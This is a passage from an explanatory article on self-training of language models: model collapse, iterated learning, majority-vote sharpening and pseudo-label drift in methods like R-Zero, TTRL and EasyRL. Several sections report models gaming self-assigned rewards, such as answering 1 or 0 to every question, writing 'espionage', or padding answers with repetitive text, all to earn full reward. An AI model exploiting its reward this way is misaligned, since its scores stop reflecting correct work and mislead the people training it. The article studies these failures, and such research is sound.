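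A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the long run in which the model keeps fluctuating around the source of the outside data. With one outside point per generation, a parameter setting whose predictions differ from the source by one bit of KL divergence is still a quarter as likely as a perfect match. More outside points keep the model closer to the source.

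King's College London's press release *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) says that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo and colleagues are more cautious in the preprint, where they state that the benefit depends on the model and the source of the data. They demonstrate the benefit of a single outside point for the Ising model and the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. A third example, the random energy model, gives every arrangement of spins its own probability, and they use it only to show collapse. According to King's College London, the researchers found a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, but have not yet tested larger networks. These results don't show that one human-written question per round could stabilize R-Zero.

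### Iterated learning

Sampling noise changes a model in random directions, so two runs from the same start can end in different places, whereas a learner's biases push it the same way every time. Researchers who study how languages evolve use the term "iterated learning" for a process in which each learner picks up a language from the previous learner's speech and then teaches the next.

The mathematical version uses Bayesian learners, who start with a prior (how probable they consider each hypothesis before seeing any data) and update it on what they hear to get a posterior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes Griffiths and Kalish's 2007 proof that a chain of such learners converges to the prior if each learner chooses a hypothesis at random according to its posterior. In the long run, the language reflects what the learners expected to hear and retains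 nothing of the original.

Suppose every learner begins 80% confident that a language forms its past tense with a regular rule and 20% confident that it uses an irregular one. Each learner hears one verb from the previous speaker, and 30% of the time that verb fits the rule the speaker doesn't use. After hearing an irregular-sounding verb, the learner compares 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the regular rule with 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for the irregular one, which gives the regular rule a probability of 63%. After a regular-sounding verb, that probability is 90%. If learners choose a rule at random with these probabilities, 80% of the speakers in a long chain will use the regular rule, even if the first speaker used the irregular one.

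If learners instead always pick the more probable hypothesis, they all choose the regular rule, whichever verb they hear. The irregular rule disappears in one generation, even though the learners' initial leaning towards the regular rule was only 80%. This exaggeration depends on weak evidence. If only 10% of verbs were misleading, these learners would follow whatever they heard, and the two rules would end up equally common.

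Jangjoo and colleagues' formula gives a similar exaggeration for their models. When each generation picks the most probable parameters given the data and a prior, the long-run distribution of parameters, if one exists, is proportional to the square of the prior. A parameter value four times as likely as another under the prior ends up sixteen times as likely. The prior can therefore stop a model from collapsing to a single output while also pulling it away from the original data.

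A language model's closest equivalent to a prior is the set of tendencies it has from its design and earlier training. Guo and colleagues credit Ren and colleagues (2024) with formalizing the connection. Ren and colleagues proved that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a language model's existing biases if its learning from examples in a prompt approximates Bayesian inference. Their experiments also used examples in prompts, without changing the model's parameters.

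Guo and colleagues tested the idea by retraining two models with about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, over ten generations of 50,000 passages each. Every generation started from the same base model, so only the text carried over from one generation to the next. This matches the theory, in which each learner has the same prior, but differs from R-Zero, where the changed model carries over into the next round.

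Their main test measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. They argue that ordinary model collapse should make it fall steadily, while iterated learning should make it rise first, because regular patterns are easier to learn, and then fall, because nothing requires the text to communicate anything. Starting from natural text, the compositionality score peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Starting from artificial text that was already highly regular, it rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33. The later falls are large, but a rise of 0.02 from such regular text is weak evidence that the early increase is more than the removal of irregularities in the original text.

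This pattern resembles the early gains and later declines of self-evolving models, but compositionality is a property of language and is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct. Guo and colleagues describe the link between iterated learning and language models as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

Data doesn't always degrade when it passes through a chain of learners. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes simplified neural networks that settle on a stable, structured dataset when each generation learns from the one before. Repeated learning can clean up the data if the learner's biases suit the task, but otherwise it builds the learner's mistakes into the data.

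### What selection changes

In the training loops described so far, every sample has had the same chance of influencing the next generation. A reward gives some outputs more weight than others, and a filter discards some of them. Either kind of selection can remove errors that the model would otherwise learn to repeat. If a program checked Briesch and colleagues' expressions and discarded the false ones, the loop could not drift toward false expressions, whatever it started from.

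Guo and colleagues compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. One chose passages at random, and the other kept those that a larger model scored highest for question answering, consistency and summarization. Only the quality filter sustained compositionality, so the benefit came from which passages it kept, not merely from having less text. The larger model also provided outside help, which an unguided loop would lack.

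Selection can also narrow a model far faster than sampling noise does. If each generation in the Gaussian example keeps only the half of its samples closest to the mean, about 14% of the variance remains after one generation, even with unlimited samples. Without selection, and with 100 samples per generation, the expected variance takes about 194 generations to fall that far. Keeping the half farthest from the mean would increase the variance by about 86%.

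Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024), in *Learning by Surprise*, found a similar contrast in language models. They ranked documents by perplexity, which here measures how poorly the current model predicts each one. Fine-tuning on the documents with the lowest perplexity made collapse worse, while fine-tuning on those with the highest reduced it, in some cases as effectively as training on human text alone. They chose the high-perplexity documents from a pool that included the original human documents as well as generated ones, so part of the benefit may have come from picking more human text.

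However, an unusual answer may be either an insight or a mistake, so how surprising it is doesn't show whether it is true. R-Zero's Solver has the opposite problem, because its reward favours the answers it already gives most often, much like keeping the samples closest to the mean.

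## Why does rewarding agreement make a model more certain but not more correct?

Rewarding answers that match the majority makes the most common answer even more common, whether it is right or wrong. Researchers call this sharpening. In one paper, He and colleagues calculated where sharpening leads if a model keeps answering the same question and learning from the majority vote.

### The update multiplies the odds

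The calculation starts from a standard objective in reinforcement learning. The model should make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × (KL divergence of the model from a reference model)

The positive number β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Exactly one distribution maximizes the quantity:

new probability of an output = reference probability × e^(reward/β) ÷ Z

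Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives the maximum because the objective can be rewritten as β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the model from the formula's distribution. Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when that divergence is zero, which means the model matches the formula.

Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to outputs that end in the majority answer and 0 to the others. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of each output that ends in the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the majority answer starts with a total probability of p, this multiplies its odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

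Suppose β is 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%. Its odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. One round of training multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, which raises them to 1.81, or a probability of 64%. He and colleagues then use the updated model as the reference for the next round, which multiplies the odds by e again.

| Full updates | Majority answer | All other answers | Others, as a fraction of the row above |
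|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 60.0% | |
| 1 | 64.4% | 35.6% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.41 |
| 4 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.38 |

This calculation does not depend on which answer is correct. If the correct answer is one of the others and starts at 30%, four updates reduce it to about 1.3%.

The climb toward 100% depends on replacing the reference each round. If the original model remained the reference, the best value would stay at 64% however long training went on. With realistic settings, though, even a fixed reference offers little protection. He and colleagues used no KL penalty by default, and when they tried one, they set β to 0.005. At that setting, one full update would multiply the odds by e^200, or about 10^87. Real training steps are far smaller, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine the pace, and β hardly matters. This may be why the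 penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

### What the theorem covers

He and colleagues state the general result as a theorem. If the majority answer never changes and its probability rises in every round, that probability converges to 1 geometrically, at a rate of e^(−1/β). For β = 1, the combined probability of the other answers should shrink to about 0.37 of its previous value each round. In the table, that fraction starts at 0.59 and gradually approaches 0.37, so the stated rate describes only the later rounds.

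The second assumption is also too weak. A probability that goes from 40% to 50%, 55% and 57.5%, halving its distance to 60% each time, rises forever and never passes 60%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that every update covers at least some fixed share of the distance to the best value. The probability then converges to 1, but the stated rate applies only if every update covers the full distance. If each update covers a tenth of the distance, the final rate for β = 1 is about 0.94 instead of 0.37. Starting from 40%, ten such updates raise the probability to about 63%, slightly less than one full update would.

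In the end point that He et al. describe as a deterministic model, only the final answer becomes certain. The formula preserves the original proportions among outputs that reach the majority answer, so the model can still write different derivations.

An experiment tested these assumptions by training a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer to each problem started with only 7% to 15% of the samples. Even when its lead was very small, it stayed the most common throughout training and had 98.5% to 99.8% of the samples after 50 steps.

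Ordinary training uses far fewer samples. If a model is split 55–45 between two answers, a vote of eight samples goes to the less likely one about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often such accidents decide the outcome. In a simulated question with ten options and two close leaders, the answer that started second won 30% of the time. Larger training steps give chance more influence. By the paper's formula for small gaps, quadrupling the step size has the same effect as halving the leader's initial advantage, which would raise that 30% to about 40%.

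One answer has usually won long before the model looks certain. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one answer reaches 95%. In the real training runs that they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to a different answer. They also found that the initial leader can be at a disadvantage in a real network, because answers share parameters. Training that makes the unpopular answers less likely also lowers the probability of whichever leading answer is more closely tied to them. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the majority answer stays fixed when a question has a clear favourite, but not when the leading answers are close.

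### Rewards for confidence

Some methods skip the vote and reward the model's confidence in its own text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analysed a simple case where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the original model gives the whole output. With this reward, the same formula raises every output's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. When β = 1, it squares them, so probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% become about 47%, 26% and 26%.

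He et al. extend their argument to any reward that is higher for more probable outputs. If one output's reward is Δ higher than another's, a full update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^(Δ/β). The favoured output becomes more probable and keeps its advantage, so the next update widens the ratio again. They give a proof sketch and work through the step for probability rewards and majority voting.

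He and colleagues leave self-certainty, a reward for next-token distributions that are far from uniform, out of their sketch. An improbable output can score well because the reward depends on how peaked each distribution is, not on which token the model drew. They argue that self-certainty still pushes the model toward peaked distributions. Rewards for low average entropy, which their sketch does include, seem to have the same problem, because an output can begin with an unlikely word and continue very predictably.

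Voting and probability rewards can also sharpen a model toward different answers. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 by twelve derivations with a probability of 5% each, and the answer 10 by two derivations with a probability of 20% each. Voting picks 12, by 60% to 40%. Squaring each derivation's probability and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives more weight to the two likelier derivations, which raises the share of the answer 10 from 40% to 73%.

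### Training on one problem at a time

To see how sharpening affects individual problems, He and colleagues picked 25 random problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each for 100 passes. The reward was the average log-probability of the output's tokens, so the experiment tests a confidence reward, not majority voting. They judged correctness by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

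In 22 of the 25 cases, the model became more confident in the answer it started with, whether that was right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. That is a 12% rate of change, but with so few problems the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

The two exceptions, problems that the model learned to answer correctly, may still fit the theory. During training, the sample with the highest reward was usually right on these problems, even while the greedy answer was wrong. Taking the most likely token at every step doesn't always produce the most likely complete output, so that complete output may already have been correct even though greedy decoding missed it. In that case, training sharpened the model toward it.

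In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and again trained the model on one problem at a time. Each run made the model more certain of a wrong answer, yet it learned to answer two other problems correctly. In a related run, they trained on 32 problems whose initial majority answers were nearly all wrong, and scores on two competition exams still improved.

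The researchers attribute this to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps wherever its preferences are sound. But the two test problems make this look easier than it is. Both had gone from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment, so the researchers already knew that a little sharpening would correct them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, but not how often this helps.

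### How wrong labels can correct other problems

The theorem treats each question in isolation, while a real update changes parameters that all questions share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that with 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems. In the first batch of one run, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

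Wrong labels damage an update if they push the model in a similar direction. Otherwise they largely cancel out, while the correct labels reinforce one another. Wilson and colleagues showed this by corrupting rewards based on true answers in two ways and comparing the expected updates with the uncorrupted one. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the similarity stayed at 1 within the margin of error. When they flipped the same share using a rule based on response length, it fell to 0.29. When the rule flipped about 31%, the similarity fell slightly below 0.

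Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips. Across five models, the expected update from votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers. The benefit carried over to problems outside the training set. Before training, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 problems in a set of 134 of the hardest from MATH500. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

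Training on votes still corrected much less than training on true answers. Wilson and colleagues ran both for 20 steps and measured the gains on all 500 problems.

| Training reward | Gain in accuracy of a single sample | Gain in accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Voting achieved about 90% of the improvement in single answers but only about a quarter of the improvement in the model's favoured answers. Most of its benefit came from making single answers match the answer the model could already reach by voting. The runs were short and used only one model. Wilson and colleagues found that the voting errors accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would.

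The cancelling of errors also can't explain He and colleagues' second experiment, where each run trained on a single problem, so no other labels could offset the wrong one. Cancelling fits their results with TTRL better. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME without the answers. Before training, a vote of 1,024 samples was right 50.8% of the time. If training had only sharpened the model toward its initial majority answer on each problem, single answers could have reached at most about that figure. They reached 68.1%. The gain of 17 points amounts to about five of the 30 problems, but it is too large to be sharpening alone. The smaller 1.5B model also beat its original vote, by 11.6 points.

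Training on some problems can also make a model worse at others. Wang and colleagues found that a small Qwen model trained by majority vote on AMC problems learned to solve some new ones but began to fail others for which its majority answer was initially correct. They attribute these losses to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models a more extreme outcome, in which the model gives every problem the same answer. The setup has many yes-or-no problems, half leaning yes and half leaning no. Each problem has its own parameters, which learn only from that problem, but one shared parameter learns from all of them and can shift every answer toward yes. A small chance shift toward yes creates more yes majorities, which push the shared parameter further. With three samples per vote, this feedback grows while the chance of a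 yes answer on each problem is between about 21% and 79%, and fades outside that range. Whether the model collapses to one answer depends on whether the individual problems settle before the shared push overtakes them. In a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

### When sharpening helps

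Setting aside these effects between problems, sharpening raises accuracy if a model's most common answers are right more often than its answers overall. Suppose a model faces ten questions. On seven, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is 48%. Complete sharpening, which makes it always give its most common answer, raises accuracy to 70%, but the model then never answers the last three correctly. Now suppose the right answer is the most common one on only four questions, where the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other six, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer more often. Complete sharpening then lowers accuracy from 42% to 40%.

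Either way, the change happens only once, because further voting adds nothing when every sample already agrees with the vote. This explains an early rise followed by a plateau, even when nothing is wrong with the training.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this potential as the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of the answers that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its answers. If the check is agreement with the majority, the gap in the first ten-question example is 70 − 48, or 22 points. A check unrelated to correctness has a gap of zero, and one that is more likely to pass wrong answers than right ones has a negative gap.

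Song and colleagues mostly had models grade their own answers instead of voting. They drew 128 answers per question from models of the time and found that the gain from self-grading depended heavily on the task. On factual questions, it stayed below one point for every Qwen2 model tested, up to 72 billion parameters. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, only the largest models benefited. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and grading its own answers added 17 points, while the smaller versions gained almost nothing.

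With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no useful gap on mathematics. The relative gap, which measures improvement as a share of the improvement still possible, grew with the computation used in pretraining. Qi and colleagues later found a similar threshold on logic puzzles. A model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them, while models with 12 billion or more came closer to the results of training with true answers. However, the threshold varies by task and model family, and Qi and colleagues cite other studies in which models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters improved.

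When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. After the first round, the two smaller models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on. Song and colleagues traced the excess to better formatting, which supports the suspicion that some of R-Zero's first-round gain also came from formatting.

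Huang, Block and colleagues argue that self-checking can help because a model may contain knowledge that ordinary sampling doesn't bring out. Calculating the probability of a finished answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. Training can therefore make good answers easier to produce without adding any information. To test this, they drew 50 answers per question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding across seven models and six tasks. On mathematics problems, correct answers from Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, were noticeably more probable than its incorrect ones.

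The method also needs "coverage", meaning that the original model must give good answers enough probability to appear among the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50 samples and a 63% chance in 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers. But this approach also searches for answers the model rates highly, so it doesn't help if those ratings are wrong.

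### Model Collapse Step

It is hard to judge in advance how well a model's confidence matches correctness. He et al. suggest gauging this by training the model on majority votes until it breaks down. Their measure, Model Collapse Step, is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the majority vote and the true answer assign the same reward.

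The first comparison used two pairs of models. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy was near zero by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size with further training on worked solutions stayed above 80% throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version with similar further training improved at first but later collapsed. In a wider comparison, every Llama variant eventually collapsed, while the Qwen models specialized in mathematics or trained on worked solutions stayed stable for the whole run.

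Larger models declined sooner in these experiments, whereas in the R-Zero experiments they declined later. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and the 3-billion-parameter OctoThinker outlasted the 8-billion one by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models respond more strongly to faulty rewards. The two results may not conflict, because these models trained on a fixed set of human-written problems, while R-Zero's Challenger adapts its questions to the Solver.

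He and colleagues then tested whether the collapse step predicts how much a model gains from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later gained more on the 2024 AIME. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Finding it also took fewer tokens than running the full training, 1.19 billion for all seven models instead of 6.66 billion.

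There are only seven models, and they fall into two clusters. With the fastest settings, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22, and the other four between steps 112 and 195. A strong correlation may therefore reflect mostly the difference between the two groups, and is weak evidence that the measure can rank models within a group.

He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no true answers, but their formula for reward accuracy uses them. The measure detects failure only at a very late stage, because reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the majority answer is wrong on almost every question and hardly any sample gives a different wrong answer. Sharpening starts to do more harm than good before then, so the collapse step can't be used to decide when to stop training.

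## How do wrong answers take over as training labels?

Researchers can measure concept drift in a model that trains on its own votes by comparing label accuracy with the self-assigned reward. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label matches the true answer. The self-assigned reward is the share of the model's samples that match the pseudo-label. Training always produces the reward, but researchers need true answers to calculate label accuracy. If label accuracy falls while the reward rises, the model is increasingly agreeing with itself on wrong answers.

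Sharpening alone would not cause such a fall in label accuracy, because it leaves each question's most common answer in place. Accuracy drops only if training replaces correct majority answers with wrong ones.

### One answer for every question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math model, on human-written problems, using its majority-vote answers as labels. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. The researchers used three training sets: 12,000 MATH problems, 919 old AIME problems, and DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems. For comparison, they also trained the model on the true answers.

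At its peak, training on answers chosen by vote roughly doubled the base model's average score on three competition tests. With the MATH and AIME training sets, it matched the best results of training on true answers. With DAPO, it kept pace at first and peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. The model's accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving.

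At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,087 steps, so the peak came around the middle of the first pass. Repeated practice on the same problems therefore can't explain the collapse. On MATH, a similar collapse came only after more than two passes.

As accuracy on DAPO fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with a few incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1. For example, its full response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a 1.

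This response earns the maximum reward because an answer that all 32 samples share always matches the majority. Shafayat and colleagues note that giving an identical response to every question is optimal under their training objective. The vote can't reverse the collapse because, as in GRPO, samples that all earn the same reward produce no update. Only a very weak KL penalty still pulls the model back.

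One answer can spread across unrelated questions only if training on some of them affects the others. Ding's account, in which questions share a push toward one answer, fits this pattern, but Ding demonstrated it only in simplified models and a small transformer. Even Qwen3-14B-Base, which is larger than any model in the R-Zero experiments, collapsed on DAPO, though it stayed stable on MATH.

The model can also collapse to one answer while its reasoning stays sound. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on 1,024 science problems. It improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving 0 as its final answer to every question. In one problem, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose had to be dissolved in 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration. In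 another, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction. It then answered 0 to both and received full reward.

In these two examples, the model could still solve the problem, and the damage was limited to the final answer. A test graded only on final answers would give this model the same score as one that writes "espionage".

### Fixed labels and moving labels

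Wrong labels alone do not seem to cause this collapse. In another experiment, Shafayat and colleagues labeled every problem once, by a vote among the base model's answers, and kept those labels for the whole run. Some of the labels were wrong, but training stayed stable and the model performed about as well as it did with continually updated labels.

A model that answers 1 to every problem earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1, as long as the labels are fixed. But if the labels are updated to follow the model's answers, then once it answers 1 often enough, 1 becomes the label and training rewards that answer whether or not it is correct.

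Rahman and colleagues also tested fixed labels. In a set of 2,048 problems, they replaced a random share of the true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well on the tests as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model trained on graph puzzles, got worse once half the labels were wrong.

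These errors are probably less harmful than those of a real vote, because Rahman and colleagues chose the corrupted problems at random, while votes tend to be wrong on the hardest ones. Their results still suggest that a model can tolerate many wrong labels if those labels don't change with its answers.

### Tuning changes when the collapse comes

He et al. found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, training on majority-vote answers matched or beat training on true answers on three competition tests. Later, test scores and reward accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

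Reward accuracy can fall a long way even if no label changes. Suppose the true answer is 12 and the pseudo-label is 10, with 20% of samples answering 10, 10% answering 12, and the rest giving other wrong answers. The remaining 70% get a reward of 0 whether they are scored against the pseudo-label or the true answer, so reward accuracy is 70% even though the label is wrong. If training raises the share answering 10 to 90% and cuts the share answering 12 to 2%, reward accuracy falls to 8%. A wrong label therefore does little damage while the model's answers are scattered, but more as they converge on that label.

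He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent the decline. For five rewards that need no true answers, they varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even with the most stabilizing choices combined, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

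The five rewards failed in three different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Matching the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole output | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average entropy over the tokens | Repetitive text |
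| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the chosen tokens | Repetitive text |

The probability reward favours short answers because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores about 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003. The two entropy rewards use averages, so padding an answer can raise these rewards. If a hundred-token answer averages 0.4 bits of entropy per token, adding another hundred almost perfectly predictable tokens halves the average to 0.2 bits. A model can easily produce such tokens by repeating a phrase.

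Self-certainty was one of the two slowest rewards to fail in these runs, but Rahman and colleagues found that it collapsed in every setting they tried. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable on mathematics under majority voting, collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. Rahman and colleagues used nearly the same settings throughout, whereas He and colleagues had tuned them separately for each reward. The ranking of the rewards may therefore depend on tuning and the model.

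He and colleagues suggest that the eventual decline reflects a fundamental limit of these rewards rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is strong for the model they tuned most thoroughly, but when they compared models, a small Qwen model further trained on worked solutions did not collapse during the run. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting brought lasting gains only to a model specialized in mathematics. But Shafayat and colleagues' model was also specialized in mathematics and collapsed on DAPO, so a stable run may have ended too soon to show a collapse.

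Entropy is an unreliable warning sign. In He and colleagues' majority-vote run, entropy fell faster than it did with true answers as labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model, entropy over the whole response was high because the tokens before the final answer were almost random, even though the answer itself was completely predictable.

### When the model writes the questions

People supplied the questions in all these experiments. A Challenger makes the problem harder to avoid because it keeps generating questions that are difficult for the Solver.

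Harder problems seem to speed up the collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model only on the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse during three passes through the data. The self-assigned reward quickly rose to about 0.9 and stayed there, so the model could gain little more reward by no longer solving the problems. They could pick the easy problems either by the base model's true success rate or by how often its answers agreed. They suggest that on harder problems, becoming consistent is easier for a model than learning the task.

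R-Zero selects questions in nearly the opposite way, favouring those on which about half the Solver's answers agree and discarding those on which nearly all agree. The discarded questions are easy and teach the Solver little, but their labels tend to be the most reliable, since answers with more agreement are generally more likely to be correct. The questions that produce the largest updates therefore tend to have less reliable labels.

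When only half of the model's answers to a question agree, the resulting label can still be right more than half the time, because the other answers may be scattered. Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's pseudo-labels against answers from a stronger model and found that 79% were correct in the first round and 63% in the third. If every wrong label cancelled the benefit of one correct label, the net benefit from 100 questions would fall by more than half, from 79 − 21 = 58 to 63 − 37 = 26. This estimate is pessimistic, because Wilson and colleagues showed that wrong labels often push the model in different directions and partly cancel each other out.

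*AERO* (2026) reports a lower figure for another loop that writes its own questions, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06% over five rounds. An alternative labelling method, Independent Counterfactual Correction, was consistently more accurate, but its accuracy also fell.

*AERO* attributes the fall in label accuracy to the questions becoming harder. If so, accuracy could fall even if the model were improving. The fall still matters for training because the model learns from those labels, but it doesn't show that the model has drifted. Researchers would need to test each round's model on the same questions to find out.

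### A loop whose labels improved

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind R-Few, made that comparison for a method called EasyRL in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*. EasyRL starts with 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with true answers and 18,000 harder ones without. It first trains the model on the easy problems, using their true answers.

The model then answers each unlabelled problem twice. If the two answers agree, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. The method then selects the 30% of remaining problems with the lowest measured uncertainty. For each of these, the model reviews its proposed answers and either picks one or solves the problem again. The method leaves the rest for later rounds. Each round trains on the newly labelled problems together with the original 2,000.

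The table gives the percentage of pseudo-labels that were correct. In the first three columns of figures, each round's model relabelled the full pool of 18,000 problems. The last two columns cover only the problems left over from earlier rounds.

| Model | Full pool, round 1 | Full pool, round 2 | Full pool, round 3 | Leftover problems, round 2 | Leftover problems, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
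| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9 | 37.1 | 38.3 | 24.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 29.5 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.7 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.4 | 13.9 |

All three models got better at labelling the same pool, mostly between the first and second rounds. But the new labels used for training got worse, because the method had already taken the problems that were easier for the models. Someone who looked only at the new labels would wrongly conclude that the models were getting worse. The same could be happening in *AERO*, but its published figures aren't enough to tell.

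The 1.5B model's average score on five mathematics tests also rose in each of the three rounds, from 37.1 to 38.6 and then 40.3, even though about 86% of its new labels in the third round were wrong. The 2,000 true answers probably helped. Only about 314 of the 2,284 new labels in that round were correct, but with the true answers included, about 2,314 of the 4,284 labels were correct, or 54%.

When Yu, Zhang and colleagues ran this model for two more rounds, its average was 40.4 in the fourth round and 39.5 in the fifth. They suggest that errors in the pseudo-labels may have built up. But the fall in the fifth round comes almost entirely from two fewer correct answers on a test of 40 problems, so it could easily be chance.

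EasyRL shows that a model's own labels can improve over several rounds. It is much weaker evidence that they can improve in an unguided loop, because EasyRL starts with true answers, keeps using them and takes all its questions from a human-made collection. It also trains on the more certain labels first, while R-Zero is designed to find uncertain ones.

### From wrong labels to factual drift

Yu and colleagues, who introduced R-Few, use "concept drift" to mean a model's movement away from what is factually correct or meaningful, which is broader than bad labels. The vote-training experiments support part of this idea. Several research groups saw models lose correct answers while their self-assigned reward rose, and the switch to fixed labels gives good reason to think that feedback between answers and labels was the cause.

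It is less clear that these models learned false facts. A model that correctly calculates 68.4 grams of sucrose and then answers 0 has learned to give a wrong final answer, but it can still do the chemistry. The evidence for factual drift would be stronger if errors accumulated in the reasoning, or if the model's confidence in particular false statements rose from one round to the next.

EasyRL's science tests come closer to measuring this, because Yu, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the same biology, chemistry and physics questions after each round. Average scores rose for all three models, but the questions were multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The 1.5B model went from 1.5% to 19.4%, which suggests that it mostly learned to give its answers in the required format. The 7B model finished at 30.6%, slightly above guessing. Scores this low can't show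 much about whether a model's knowledge is improving or drifting.

In their own analysis of R-Zero, Yu and colleagues measured how hard the questions were. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro, a stronger model from Google, to answer questions from different stages of training, then counted how many of the same questions the untrained Qwen3-8B-Base got wrong. Its error rate generally rose at later stages. Since this model never changed, the increase must come from the questions, which supports the idea that label accuracy falls at least partly because the questions get harder.

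The same data could be used to test drift more directly. Researchers could have the untrained model vote on the same questions as the trained Solver, then check both sets of pseudo-labels against Gemini's answers. If the trained Solver's labels were less accurate than the untrained model's, harder questions could not explain the difference. Yu and colleagues do not report this comparison.

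## Why do self-written questions grow alike or needlessly complicated?

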